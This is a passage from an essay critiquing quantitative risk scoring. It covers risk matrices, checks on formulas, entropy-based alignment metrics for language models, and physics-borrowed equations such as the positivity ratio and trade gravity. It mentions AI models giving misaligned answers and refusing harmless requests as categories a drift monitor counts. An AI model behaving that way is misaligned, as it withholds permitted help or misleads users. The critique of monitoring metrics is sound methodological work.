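- As far as the grid allows, risks of equal size get the same colour if they are red or green.

Only one three-colour 3×3 matrix meets all three. Cells with the lowest probability or the lowest severity are green, the cell with the highest probability and severity is red, and the other three are yellow. If each axis is divided into equal thirds from 0 to 1, a 30% chance of the worst possible harm is green.

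Few assessors would accept that, and many published matrices look different. According to JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, most of the oil-industry papers in one review assigned colours inconsistently, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones. The Australian government's matrix in *Risk assessment for use of AI* rates a rare event with the most serious consequences as medium and an unlikely one as high, which breaks Cox's pattern. This makes sense if the government wants extra caution about severe harm, but then the ratings don't represent expected loss.

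Cox's most serious result concerns hazards whose frequency falls as their severity rises. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) describes his example, in which frequency = z − severity. If z = 0.75 and a 2×2 matrix divides both scales at 0.5, hazards that are low on both scales get a low rating, and those that are high on one scale get a medium rating.

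A hazard on this line with severity 0.4 and frequency 0.35 gets a low rating, and its risk is 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14. A hazard with severity 0.6 and frequency 0.15 gets a medium rating, but its risk is only 0.09. Every low-rated hazard on the line has a risk of at least 0.125, and every medium-rated hazard has a risk below that. So whenever the matrix rates two of these hazards differently, it ranks them in the wrong order, while random guessing would rank half of those pairs correctly on average.

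Vatanpour and colleagues expect this negative relation to be common, because organisations work hardest to make severe events rare. The same is probably true of AI risks, since chatbots make small mistakes every day but have not caused a catastrophe. Cox acknowledged, in a passage that Wolters Kluwer quotes, that matrices can be very useful when probability and severity rise together.

### The case for using them anyway

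The damage may be smaller in practice. Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's worry on 12 infections that Canadians could catch from donated blood. Frequency and severity were negatively correlated (−0.81), the condition Cox's argument depends on, but every infection with a medium rating carried more risk than every infection with a low one. Risks within the low category still differed by a factor of 1,000. The researchers produced a wrong ranking only after they generated extra data points to fill a gap in the real data.

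They recommend keeping matrices to get staff talking about what could go wrong, as long as the rating doesn't determine the decision. Other defenders want stricter rules. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) proposes a coherent way for weather services to issue warnings from a matrix and a method for checking the warnings afterwards. In a comment on Eight to Late, Glen Alleman describes a crewed spaceflight programme that defines all five levels on each axis in specific engineering terms for each class of risk.

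A matrix also doesn't require multiplication. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) scores likelihood and impact from 1 to 3 and uses their product only to look up a category: 1 or 2 is low, 3 or 4 is medium, and 6 or 9 is high. This avoids treating a 6 as twice a 3. It still breaks one of Cox's conditions, because a vulnerability can go from likelihood 1 and impact 2 (low) to likelihood 2 and impact 3 (high) without passing through medium.

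A matrix is thus a reasonable way to sort a long list of hazards for discussion, but a poor way to compare two hazards with similar ratings or to divide a budget, which also depends on what each remedy costs and how much it helps.

### Five checks on a formula

**Units.** Every quantity in a formula should have a unit, and the units on the two sides should match. For example, attempts per year × probability of success × euros per success gives euros per year. Jack Jones, who created the FAIR method for cyber risk, says in the FAIR Institute's *Jack Jones on the Problem with "Risk Scores"* that most risk scores are numeric but not quantitative, because they have no unit.

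**Bounds.** A reader can work out the highest and lowest values a formula allows and compare them with the reported values. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, describe how the chipmaker NVIDIA scores hazards from 1 to 64:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency is a whole number from 1 to 4, and each of the other four inputs is 0.5, 1 or 2. The document's example gives disinformation a score of 49, which no combination of inputs can produce. The nearest possible scores are 48 and 64. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) objects that NVIDIA doesn't explain how it arrives at the component scores.

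A formula should give sensible answers in extreme cases, where the right answer is obvious. NVIDIA's formula calculates "severity" from duration and speed of onset, neither of which depends on how many people a hazard hurts. A sudden, permanent loss of one euro therefore gets the same severity score as a sudden, permanent loss of a million lives.

The security organisation OWASP has a scoring system for vulnerabilities in AI agents that can't rate a vulnerability above "medium" if strong mitigations are in place, however bad the vulnerability is. The system takes a standard severity score out of 10, adds points for features such as autonomy and memory, and multiplies the total by 0.67 if there are strong mitigations, so the highest possible score in that case is 6.7. OWASP calls the 0.67 provisional. It also warns users not to average the scores, which are not interval data, although its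 own formula adds and multiplies ratings.

**Circular definition.** A quantity can't explain a result if its definition already contains that result. Suppose a company defines "safety effort" as the number of incidents it expected minus the number that occurred. It will always find that years with more safety effort had fewer incidents than expected, even if nobody did any safety work.

**Resolution against noise.** The smallest change that a metric's users act on should be larger than changes that occur by chance. A kitchen scale whose reading varies by 80 grams can't detect an added gram of salt.

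### Ethical entropy

*Entropy-Based Measurement of Value Drift and Alignment Work in Large Language Models* (Fadli, 2025) proposes a metric that all five checks can be tried on. The metric builds on a "Second Law of Intelligence" from an earlier paper by Fadli. According to this law, AI systems drift from their intended goals unless developers keep doing "alignment work". It is modeled on the second law of thermodynamics, under which the entropy of an isolated system never decreases.

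The entropy in Fadli's metric is Shannon entropy, which measures how unpredictable an outcome is. An outcome with probability p has a surprise of −ln p, where ln is the natural logarithm. The surprise is zero for a certain outcome and large for a rare one. Entropy is the average surprise:

S = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … )

S is measured in nats. It is 0 if all of a model's responses fall into one category, and ln 2 ≈ 0.69 if they divide evenly between two.

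Fadli sorts responses into five categories: "Helpful & Aligned", "Helpful & Misaligned", "Refusal (Aligned)", "Refusal (Misaligned)" (refusing a harmless request), and "Off-Topic/Irrelevant". The test uses 50 prompts from TruthfulQA and 50 from AdvBench, a benchmark of attacks on safeguards, and each model answers every prompt 100 times. A trained classifier assigns each response to a category, and the formula computes an entropy for each prompt from the share of responses in each category. In four model families, the less-aligned versions ended at an average of 0.70 nats and the versions with more safety training at 0.12.

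The entropy of the less-aligned models reportedly rose by 0.013 nats per step over 1,000 steps, which adds up to 13 nats. But entropy over five categories can't exceed ln 5 = 1.61 nats, and a model drifting at that rate would reach this limit within 124 steps even if it started from zero. In Fadli's chatbot case study, entropy rose from 0.32 to 0.68 nats in 500 interactions, or about 0.0007 nats per interaction, roughly one-eighteenth of the reported rate. A fast early rise that levels off could explain part of the gap, but Fadli's method assumes a constant rate.

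The metric does worse in extreme cases, since a model that always gives "Helpful & Misaligned" responses has an entropy of 0, the best possible score. The formula uses only the sizes of the shares, so swapping the labels "aligned" and "misaligned" doesn't change the score. It treats the behaviours as unordered categories, which Stevens called a nominal scale, although the metric's purpose depends on some behaviours being worse than others. Conversely, a model that safely answers a delicate question half the time and politely declines the other half has an entropy of 0.69 nats, about the average for the less-aligned models, even if both responses are acceptable.

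This matters because Fadli proposes that regulators set a maximum of 0.2 nats and presents the metric as a way to meet the monitoring requirements of the EU's AI Act. For a model that is always helpful, the limit works like this:

| Misaligned share of responses | Entropy (nats) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | Passes |
| 5% | 0.199 | Passes |
| 50% | 0.69 | Fails |
| 95% | 0.199 | Passes |
| 100% | 0 | Passes |

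The value also depends on how many categories someone sorts behaviour into. When Fadli used three categories instead of five, entropies fell by 0.15 to 0.22 nats, which is about the size of the regulatory limit.

The units look fine at first, since Fadli's main equation has nats per step on both sides:

change in entropy per step = entropy production − alignment work

However, Fadli also gives an approximate formula for entropy production that multiplies several quantities by the square of the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes with each training step. That would give a rate per training step, while the experiments count interactions with a user. Fadli describes no training during those interactions, and without training the learning rate is zero, so the predicted entropy production is also zero. A model can still change its behaviour in a long conversation, because the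 earlier messages become part of its input, but this formula doesn't describe that.

The calculation of "alignment work" is circular. Fadli can't observe it directly, so the paper rearranges the equation and subtracts the safety-trained model's drift from the less-aligned model's. Since the safety-trained models barely drift, the result is almost all of the less-aligned models' drift, 0.012 to 0.013 nats per step. Fadli treats these figures as evidence for the Second Law of Intelligence, but any difference in drift between two models would produce such a figure, whatever caused it. For Claude and Gemini, as Fadli acknowledges, the "base" models were earlier commercial releases, so both models in each comparison had received safety training.

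A program that prints the same insult in reply to every prompt has zero entropy and zero drift. Compared with a base model that drifts by 0.013, its alignment work is 0.013 nats per step, above the minimum of 0.01 that Fadli suggests regulators require.

Fadli also says that, for robust control, alignment work must exceed entropy production by at least 0.001 nats per step. Under the paper's definition of alignment work, this means entropy must fall by at least 0.001 nats at every step. Entropy can't go below zero, so a model that starts at 0.12 nats can meet the requirement for at most 120 steps. None of the four safety-trained models in the paper meets the requirement.

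The paper includes code for an alarm that takes 50 responses to each new prompt, calculates the entropy, and goes off if the result differs from the previous one by more than 0.001 nats. To see how much the result varies by chance, take a stable model with 97.5% of its responses in one category and 2.5% in another. Its entropy is 0.117 nats, close to the 0.12 of the safety-trained models. The usual approximation for the sampling error with n responses is:

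error = √{[p₁(ln p₁)² + p₂(ln p₂)² − S²] ÷ n}

= √{[0.975 × (ln 0.975)² + 0.025 × (ln 0.025)² − 0.117²] ÷ 50}

= √(0.327 ÷ 50) = 0.08 nats

Chance variation is thus about 80 times the alarm threshold. One stray response out of 50 raises the measured entropy from 0 to 0.098. For this model, the number of stray responses differs between two successive prompts about 73% of the time, and each difference sets off the alarm and triggers retraining, although nothing has changed. Reducing the error to 0.001 nats would take about 330,000 responses per prompt.

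The gap between 0.70 and 0.12 nats is far too large for sampling error to explain, because those averages rest on many more responses. But the 0.12 may be mostly classifier error. The classifier wrongly labels 2.1% of "Helpful & Aligned" responses as "Helpful & Misaligned", and that error alone would give a model that always behaved perfectly an entropy of about 0.10 nats.

Fadli checked how label errors affect the metric and found that adding 10% random noise changed the entropies by less than 0.02 nats, or under 3%. The test therefore probably used entropies near 0.7. For a model that always behaves well, the same noise would raise the entropy from 0 to about 0.4.

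None of these objections applies to the classifier. Three annotators labelled the responses, and their agreement was high (0.87, where 1 is perfect). The classifier reached 94.2% accuracy on validation data, and the entropies calculated from its labels correlated at 0.91 with those calculated from human labels. This correlation shows that the classifier can reproduce human judgements of the categories, but it is not evidence that entropy measures misalignment, because both sets of entropies come from the same formula.

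The raw category frequencies, which Fadli's code returns alongside the entropy, also pass these checks. A figure such as "misaligned in 4% of responses to these prompts" is on a ratio scale, rises as behaviour gets worse, and has a sampling error that is easy to calculate. A regulator would learn more from it than from the entropy.

### The Intelligence Entropy Principle

Liu (2026), in *Intelligence Entropy Principle and the ADE Stability Engineering Framework*, applies the same analogy to teams of AI agents. Liu is more careful about its status and calls it an engineering principle, not a physical law, partly to avoid raising false hopes of precise measurement. The paper then gives an equation for how disorder S grows with time t:

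S(t) = S₀ × e^(αt)

S₀ is the disorder at the start and α is the growth rate. The paper's curves use assumed values of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 for α. Even at 0.05, disorder at t = 1,000 is about 5 × 10²¹ times its starting value, and the equation has no upper limit. If a system starts with no disorder, S₀ is zero and S stays at zero, which contradicts the principle that such systems drift towards disorder on their own. Fadli's constant drift and Liu's exponential growth can't both follow from the second law of thermodynamics, which gives no rate.

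Liu then divides α by a "model capability coefficient" between 0 and 1, so disorder grows twice as fast in a model rated 0.5 as in a model rated 1. This requires capability to be measured on a ratio scale. Liu bases the coefficient on how well a model retains context, uses tools and stays consistent, but these criteria don't establish that a model rated 1 is twice as capable as one rated 0.5.

The paper also offers a proof that sufficiently strong countermeasures keep a system stable. The proof assumes that countermeasures subtract an amount γ from the growth rate of disorder, and concludes that disorder shrinks when γ exceeds that rate. The algebra is valid, but the conclusion only restates the assumption, and it would take evidence to show whether any real countermeasure works that way.

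Liu does report measurements relevant to countermeasures. In about 100,000 trials, information passed from one agent to another disappeared without an error message 69 to 98% of the time. A protocol that verified delivery reduced this to about 0%. These loss rates are plain frequencies, so an engineer can use them without accepting the exponential equation.

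## Equations borrowed from physics that failed

Fadli and Liu took entropy from thermodynamics, where more than a century of measurement supports it. Physicists trust an equation because they can measure its variables, can explain why the relation holds, know its constants, and know the conditions under which it stops working. Someone who moves the equation to psychology or economics has to establish all four again, because the formula alone doesn't provide them.

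### What the Lorenz equations rest on

The Lorenz equations, which two psychologists later applied to happiness, describe a layer of fluid heated from below. If the bottom is hot enough, warm fluid rises, cools and sinks, and the layer turns over in rolls.

Sokal (2015), in *Physics envy in psychology*, traces where the equations came from. In 1916, Lord Rayleigh wrote down the equations for the flow and temperature throughout the layer, using the established laws of fluid dynamics. In 1962, Barry Saltzman split the motion into an infinite number of wave patterns and found by computer that in some situations all but three die out. Edward Lorenz kept only those three in 1963:

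dX/dτ = −σX + σY

dY/dτ = rX − Y − XZ

dZ/dτ = −bZ + XY

The left sides are rates of change, and τ is time in units that suit the fluid. X is the speed at which the fluid turns over, Y is the temperature difference between rising and sinking fluid, and Z is how far the temperature departs from an even change with height. σ is the ratio of the fluid's viscosity to the rate at which heat spreads through it, about 7 for water at room temperature and 0.7 for air. The constant b depends on the shape of the rolls, and r is proportional to the temperature difference between bottom and top. The equations are realistic only if the heating is slightly stronger than convection needs to start, because stronger heating produces patterns that Lorenz left out of the equations.

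They became famous because their solutions can be chaotic, which means that they never settle down or repeat and that tiny differences at the start grow quickly. Steady convection becomes unstable when r passes

r_crit = σ(σ + b + 3) ÷ (σ − b − 1)

Saltzman had picked σ = 10 and b = 8/3 as convenient values for an illustration, and Lorenz kept them. These values give r_crit = 24.7368.

### How 2.9013 came about

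In 2005, Barbara Fredrickson and Marcial Losada published *Positive Affect and the Complex Dynamics of Human Flourishing* in *American Psychologist*. They claimed that people flourish if their ratio of positive to negative emotions is between 2.9013 and 11.6346, and languish otherwise. They applied the same limits to individuals, couples and groups of any size. Other scholars had cited the paper 322 times by April 2013, and Fredrickson had written a popular book about the 3-to-1 ratio.

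Brown, Sokal and Friedman (2013), in *The Complex Dynamics of Wishful Thinking*, traced the two numbers back through three papers. The work began in a laboratory that Losada ran in the 1990s for EDS, a computer services company. Observers behind one-way mirrors watched 60 business teams of eight people in meetings and coded their remarks as positive or negative, about others or about themselves, and inquiring or advocating. For each team, Losada counted the statistically significant correlations in the coded remarks over time, which he called "nexi". The best teams averaged 32 nexi, the middle teams 22 and the worst 18.

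In a 1999 paper, Losada declared that X in the Lorenz equations was the balance of inquiry and advocacy, Y the balance of other and self, and Z the ratio of positivity to negativity. He set r equal to the number of nexi and kept σ = 10 and b = 8/3. But when r is 32, Z swings between about 10 and 50, which is absurd for a ratio of positive to negative remarks in a meeting. In 2004, Losada and Emily Heaphy therefore replaced the definition of Z with a formula for the ratio:

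positivity ratio = (nexi − 1 − i) ÷ b

Here i = 16 is the value of Z at which they started their computer simulation. Fredrickson and Losada then put r_crit in place of the number of nexi:

(24.7368 − 1 − 16) ÷ (8/3) = 2.9013

The arithmetic is correct, and the exact answer is the fraction 441/152. However, it depends entirely on three constants that nobody had measured in people. Other values give other tipping points:

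| σ | b | i | Critical positivity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (Saltzman's illustration) | 8/3 | 16 | 2.90 |
| 16 | 8/3 | 16 | 4.17 |
| 7 (water at room temperature) | 8/3 | 16 | 3.60 |
| 10 | 8/3 | 10 | 5.15 |
| 10 | 8/3 | 20 | 1.40 |
| 0.7 (air) | 8/3 | Any | None |

Brown and colleagues worked out the second row. They suggest that Saltzman chose 10 because it was a convenient round number. With the value for air instead, steady convection in these equations never becomes unstable, so there is no tipping point.

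The constant i shouldn't appear in the formula. When r is 32, the simulation ends up in the same long-run pattern from almost any starting value, so a formula for that pattern can't depend on where the simulation started.

The upper limit of 11.6346 is also wrong. It corresponds to r ≈ 48.0256, where Fredrickson and Losada apparently believed that chaos ends, but chaotic and regular behaviour alternate up to at least r ≈ 200. Near 48.026 there is only an extremely narrow window of regular behaviour. Taken literally, the model implies that a person stops flourishing when the ratio reaches about 11.6347 and starts again at about 11.6352.

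### What did not carry over

The equations require quantities that change smoothly and can be tracked from moment to moment. Losada's observers coded separate remarks, and none of the three papers explains how these became smooth curves or presents such curves for any team. Brown and colleagues also point out that X and Y take negative values in the Lorenz system, but a ratio of remarks can't be negative. X and Y could be negative if they were differences between counts, but their values would then depend on whether someone counts remarks per minute or per hour, whereas the Lorenz variables have no units.

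Losada justified the law mostly by the words he used to describe teams. He wrote that good teams worked in a "buoyant" atmosphere and that poor ones were stuck in a "viscous" one, and buoyancy and viscosity both matter in convection. Brown and colleagues reply that one could equally call a team "sparky" and predict its emotions from the physics of electrical discharge in air. For the term XY, Losada argued that inquiry and concern for others interact, so their product should drive the emotional atmosphere. But he didn't explain why he multiplied them, when many other formulas also represent an interaction, or why he left out interactions with Z. The equations also assume that the rate of change depends only on the present state, so nobody in a meeting would react to anything said five minutes earlier unless it was still reflected in the three variables.

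The claimed range fails a simple arithmetic check. Brown and colleagues infer that nexi are probably links from one team member to another, so a team of eight can have at most 8 × 7 = 56. On that reading, a couple can have at most two, and the formula gives a positivity ratio of (2 − 17) × 3/8 = −5.6, which is impossible for a ratio of two counts. A team of five can have at most 20 nexi and a ratio of 1.1, so by the formula it could never flourish.

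Strong data can also justify a borrowed equation without any theory. Brown and colleagues accept that a researcher may guess an equation and then show that it describes the system, and the gravity equation of trade gained much of its standing this way. Fredrickson and Losada wrote in 2005 that the model's curves matched the laboratory data, but the 1999 paper they cited contains no such comparison. The closest thing to a test is in the 2004 paper, where the formula gives ratios of 5.625, 1.875 and 0.375 for the three groups of teams, compared with 5.614, 1.855 and 0.363 in the data. The match is close, but there are only three points, and Brown and colleagues conclude that Losada and Heaphy introduced the offset and the scaling to make the model fit them.

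Three Finnish researchers wrote in 2008 that the reasoning behind the equations was unclear, and the mathematician Andrés Navas published a short critique in 2011, but neither had much effect. Nick Brown was a part-time master's student when he wrote to Sokal, a physicist, in November 2011. According to Sokal, *American Psychologist* rejected their critique after ten days and reversed the decision within three hours of an appeal.

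### Is there a tipping point anyway?

A conclusion can be true even when its derivation is wrong. Fredrickson (2013) said in *Updated Thinking on Positivity Ratios* that she lacked the expertise to defend the mathematics, and Losada chose not to reply. She argued that the data still supported a simpler claim, that a higher ratio is better "within bounds", and that whether tipping points exist should be tested further. She and Losada also published a correction that withdrew the model and its predictions but not the rest of the 2005 paper. The 2004 paper later received an expression of concern, according to Retraction Watch's *“Positivity ratio” research now subject to an expression of concern*.

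Fredrickson's main evidence came from two groups of students who reported their emotions daily for 28 days. In the first group, the average ratio was 3.2 for students rated as flourishing on a questionnaire and 2.3 for the others. In the second, the averages were 3.4 and 2.1. In both groups, the two averages fall on either side of 2.9, and Fredrickson suggested that this was unlikely to be chance because it happened twice.

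Brown, Sokal and Friedman (2014) answered in *The Persistence of Wishful Thinking* that these averages can't reveal a tipping point. Even if well-being rises in a straight line with the ratio, a group with high well-being will have a higher average ratio than a group with low well-being. The two averages will lie on either side of many numbers, including 2.5 and 3.0. Fredrickson and Losada discarded the information that could have distinguished a sudden jump in well-being from a steady rise when they sorted the students into two groups.

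The raw data no longer exist, but the published statistics contain enough to test the tipping point roughly. A t-statistic divides the difference between two averages by its standard error, so Brown and colleagues could work backwards from it to the spread of the ratios. In the first group, with 36 flourishing students, 51 others and t = 2.32, the standard deviation comes out as

(3.2 − 2.3) ÷ (2.32 × √(1/36 + 1/51)) = 1.78

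This is large compared with the gap of 0.9 between the averages. If the ratios follow a bell curve, about 36% of the students who were not flourishing were above 2.9013, and about 43% of those who were flourishing were below it. The bell curve is only an approximation, because ratios can't be negative. But even without assuming a bell curve, an average of 2.3 and a standard deviation of 1.78 are possible only if at least one student who was not flourishing had a ratio of about 3.7 or more.

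Fredrickson also cited a study of 239 adults by Diehl and colleagues, in which people with ratios above 2.9 were more likely to be flourishing. She acknowledged that among middle-aged and older people, even those who were languishing averaged 3 or more. The study is even stronger evidence against the upper limit of 11.6, because mental health kept improving up to the highest group averages, which were 14.8 in middle age and 26.7 in old age.

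The best evidence for some kind of curve came from 595 Portuguese shop workers, whose supervisors had rated their creativity. Creativity rose with the positivity ratio up to about 3.6, then fell slightly. Brown and colleagues obtained the data and plotted creativity against positive emotions as a share of all emotions, so a ratio of 3 to 1 became 75% and 9 to 1 became 90%. The share carries the same information as the ratio, but most of the curve disappeared. The small bend that remained was statistically significant. The ratio exaggerates such bends because it has no upper limit, while the creativity ratings stopped at 5. Neither scale showed any sign of a jump.

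*Positive Psychology and Romantic Scientism* (Brown, Sokal and Friedman, 2014) is a reply to several other researchers who joined the exchange. One of them, Carol Nickerson, agreed that there was no evidence for a critical ratio and added that a theory of how one person changes over time is different from a theory of how people differ from one another. The Lorenz equations describe change over time, so comparing students with one another couldn't have confirmed them, even with better statistics.

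Hämäläinen, Luoma and Saarinen, the Finnish critics of 2008, conceded that nobody had justified using the equations for emotions, but they thought the attack went too far. They argued that physicists also find their models by fitting equations to data, and that a model meant to help people reason should above all suit its purpose. Brown and colleagues replied that physicists derive most of their models from theories they have already tested, as Lorenz did. The argument about purpose has some force for a rough sketch of how moods might affect each other. It can't justify advice to aim for a particular number, because that purpose requires the number to be right.

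The tipping point no longer has any support. Both sides still agree that positive emotions correlate with well-being, a correlation that can be found without fluid dynamics.

### Catastrophe theory and a prison riot

Catastrophe theory had a similar rise and fall in the 1970s, although its mathematics was sound. The mathematician René Thom studied systems that always settle at a low point of a smooth landscape, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a valley. Outside conditions slowly reshape the landscape, and if a valley disappears, the ball suddenly rolls into another one. Thom proved that with only two such conditions, the sudden changes in a typical system take one of two basic forms near the point where they arise. The more interesting form is the cusp.

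The British mathematician Christopher Zeeman applied the cusp to stock markets, aggressive dogs and much else. In *A Model for Institutional Disturbances* (1976), he and four colleagues used it to explain unrest at Gartree, an English prison that had a riot in 1972. They proposed that disorder (x) depends on the prisoners' tension (T) and alienation (A). In its standard form, the cusp puts the possible resting levels of disorder at the solutions of

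x³ − Ax − T = 0

Zero is an arbitrary middle level on all three scales. If alienation (A) is 0 or less, disorder rises smoothly with tension (T). If A is 3, the prison stays fairly calm as tension rises, until T reaches 2 and disorder jumps from −1 to 2. When tension falls again, disorder stays high until T has dropped to −2. So if the equation is right, a prison with alienated inmates should erupt suddenly, and restoring calm should require a much lower tension than keeping it would have.

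This idea about prisons could be true, but Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann objected to the claim that mathematics supported it. In *Claims and Accomplishments of Applied Catastrophe Theory* (*Nature*, 1977), they judged that the theory had achieved nothing significant in biology or social science.

Thom's theorem applies only to systems that have a landscape. Optics has one because light takes paths on which the travel time is at a minimum or otherwise stationary, and catastrophe theory correctly describes the bright lines that sunlight makes on the floor of a swimming pool. Nobody has identified a quantity that a prison minimizes. Even for a system with a landscape, the theorem only lists the forms a sudden change can take. It doesn't imply that a sudden change will happen, so a prison where disorder always rises smoothly would be equally consistent with it.

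Measurement was another weak point. Zeeman and his colleagues had to use prison records, such as how many men reported sick or were in segregation, as stand-ins for tension and alienation, though a man may report sick because he has influenza. The theorem also allows any smooth stretching and bending of the axes, so it doesn't determine where the jumps should come on a scale of sick reports. The modellers had to place the cusp themselves, using one year of data from one prison. Because the theorem holds only near the cusp point, it also doesn't determine how far from that point the model remains valid.

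Defenders of the theory replied that a model can be a hypothesis even if no theorem implies it. The cusp makes predictions that a straight line doesn't: sudden jumps, different thresholds on the way up and down, and a range of middle values that the system rarely takes. In the late 1970s, Loren Cobb made these easier to test by adding random noise to the equation. In a simple version, the probability of finding the system at x is then proportional to

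exp(Tx + Ax²/2 − x⁴/4)

When A is large enough and T is near zero, this curve has two peaks with a dip between them. Researchers can estimate from data how T and A depend on measured quantities, then check whether the cusp fits better than a straight line or a smooth S-shaped curve. In the 2014 exchange about positivity, the psychologist Stephen Guastello argued that nonlinear models in psychology are testable and that real data support many of them. Brown and colleagues agreed that such models are testable but took no position on the results.

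This is a good reason to test catastrophe models, but it gives up the claim that made them exciting, that deep mathematics had already shown what form sudden social change must take. A better fit is also weaker evidence than it seems, because pooling data from calm and violent prisons will produce two peaks in the distribution of disorder even if no prison ever jumps from one state to the other. Measuring the same prison repeatedly as tension rises and then falls would be a much stronger test.

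### Utility as energy

Economists still disagree about whether the most important borrowing of this kind failed. Irving Fisher, who studied at Yale under the physicist Willard Gibbs, printed a table of equivalents in *Mathematical Investigations in the Theory of Value and Prices* (1892). Its main entries were these:

| Mechanics | Economics |
|---|---|
| Particle | Individual |
| Space | Commodity |
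| Force | Marginal utility or disutility |
| Work | Disutility |
| Energy | Utility |

In Fisher's economics, marginal utility (the extra satisfaction from a little more of a good) corresponds to force in mechanics. Marginal utility times quantity gives utility, just as force times distance gives energy, and a consumer comes to rest where the forces balance, as a particle does.

Philip Mirowski attacked this analogy in *More Heat than Light* (1989), a history of what economics took from physics. He argued that Fisher and other founders of modern economics copied the mathematics of energy without the principle that gives it meaning in physics, the conservation of energy. When a ball rolls down a frictionless hill, it loses potential energy and gains an equal amount of energy of motion, so the total stays the same. If utility corresponds to potential energy, then the money a person spends corresponds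 to energy of motion, and the sum of utility and spending should stay constant. No economist had given a reason to believe this, and it isn't clear what unit the sum would have.

Potential energy can also be defined only if the energy needed to move between two places against a force is the same by every path. This is true of climbing from a village to a summit against gravity, but not of moving against friction, because a longer path takes more energy. For utility, the equivalent condition is that total satisfaction must not depend on the order in which a person acquires goods. It fails if, for example, a biscuit is worth 10 units of satisfaction alone and 12 with tea, while tea is worth 10 either way. Someone who gets the tea first gains 10 + 12 = 22, and someone who gets the biscuit first gains 10 + 10 = 20, although both end up with the same snack. The two totals agree only if the biscuit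 raises the value of the tea by as much as the tea raises the value of the biscuit. Mathematicians call the general version of this condition integrability. In Mirowski's view, economists adopted it along with the mathematics and never justified it.

Economists reply that they later gave the integrability condition a meaning unrelated to energy. Modern theory requires only a consistent order of preference, not amounts of satisfaction, and it doesn't require utility plus spending to be constant. Giovanni Antonelli worked out an integrability condition for demand in 1886, and in 1915 Eugen Slutsky found one that researchers can check against purchases. Suppose the price of tea rises by one cent per gram, the shopper receives just enough extra income to be no worse off, and she buys 3 more grams of coffee a week. Then if the price of coffee rises by one cent per gram, with the same kind of compensation,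 she must buy 3 more grams of tea a week. In 1950, Hendrik Houthakker showed that integrability amounts to a rule against circular preferences. If a person's choices show that she prefers A to B and B to C, she must not choose C when she could have had A.

These conditions fail in some data. Christensen, Jorgenson and Lau (1975), in *Transcendental Logarithmic Utility Functions*, rejected the theory of demand using figures for total American consumption from 1929 to 1972. But they tested a whole country's spending, and the theory is about individuals. Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, used Canadian household surveys to test people who lived alone separately from couples. Slutsky's condition failed for the couples but not for the single people, which makes sense if two people with different preferences share a budget.

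Mirowski's charge therefore holds up well against Fisher's table, which gave no way to measure utility and no reason why it should behave like energy. The charge is much weaker against the theory economists use now, because they replaced the physical reason with one about consistent choice and tested it on purchases. The Canadian result also indicates where the theory stops working. Fadli's ethical entropy is still at the stage of Fisher's table, because it takes a law from physics and gives no independent reason why AI systems should obey it.

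## Equations borrowed from physics that held up

Economists did much better with Newton's law of gravity than Fisher did with energy. In Newton's law, the attraction between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses and falls with the square of the distance between them. The gravity equation of trade has the same form:

trade between i and j = G × (GDP of i)ᵃ × (GDP of j)ᵇ ÷ (distance)^θ

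G is a constant. A strict copy of Newton's law would set a and b to 1 and θ to 2.

### Exponents from trade data

Jan Tinbergen, a Dutch economist with a doctorate from a physics department, applied the equation to trade in 1962. He left the exponents open and estimated them from recorded trade. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

ln(trade) = ln G + a ln(GDP of i) + b ln(GDP of j) − θ ln(distance)

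Ordinary regression then finds the values of a, b and θ that bring the predictions closest to the recorded flows.

De Benedictis and Taglioni describe Tinbergen's results in *The gravity model in international trade*. Tinbergen used 18 countries at first and then 42. Trade rose with the size of both economies and fell with distance, and the equation accounted for 82% of the variation in trade. He had thought that a large country might import less because it makes more of what it needs, so the data could have contradicted the analogy with gravity on this point. Sharing a border made no significant difference.

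The distance exponent in Tinbergen's formula wasn't 2, as it is in Newton's law of gravitation. Tinbergen's student Hans Linnemann, who extended the work in 1966, saw no justification for the comparison with Newton, since nobody had ever found an exponent of 2 in trade data. *Review of the gravity model* (Capoani, 2023) likewise says the formula resembles Newton's at most metaphorically. John Stewart had followed Newton more closely in the 1940s, when he defined a "demographic force" between populations and kept the square of the distance.

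Some comparisons show the exponents almost directly. European Union countries are all about equally far from Japan and apply the same trade policy to its goods, so differences in their trade with Japan mostly reflect their size. *Gravity Equations* (Head and Mayer, 2013) found that Japan's exports to these countries in 2006 rose with their GDP to the power 1.00, and its imports from them with their GDP to the power 1.03. Head and Mayer also divided France's exports to and imports from each partner by the partner's GDP and plotted the ratios against distance. The export ratio fell with distance to the power 0.68 and the import ratio with distance to the power 0.89, though distance alone explained only about a fifth of the variation in those ratios.

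Estimates of θ vary a good deal between studies. Disdier and Head (2006), in *The Puzzling Persistence of the Distance Effect on Bilateral Trade*, gathered 1,467 estimates from 103 papers, after removing eight extreme values. The average was 0.91, and 90% of the estimates were between 0.28 and 1.55. Only one estimate in the whole collection showed trade rising with distance, and the largest was 2.33.

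An example shows how much this range matters. Country A trades €50 billion a year with country B, which has a GDP of €1 trillion and is 1,000 km away. Country C has a GDP of €3 trillion and is 5,000 km from A. If a and b are 1, the equation predicts that A trades 3 ÷ 5^θ times as much with C as with B. G and A's GDP cancel out.

| Distance exponent θ | Source of the value | Predicted trade between A and C |
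|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | Low end of the 90% range | €96 billion |
| 0.91 | Average estimate | €35 billion |
| 1.55 | High end of the 90% range | €12 billion |
| 2 | Newton's law | €6 billion |

The range is partly real, because θ may differ between kinds of goods, countries and periods, but some of it comes from chance and differences in statistical method. A value is therefore best taken from a study of similar trade. Even the average has to be checked against new data, though it has been stable so far. *The Persistence of the Distance Effect in Trade* (Dhanani, 2026), an undergraduate thesis, added 94 newer papers to the collection and found no decline in the effect of distance.

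### A derivation from economics

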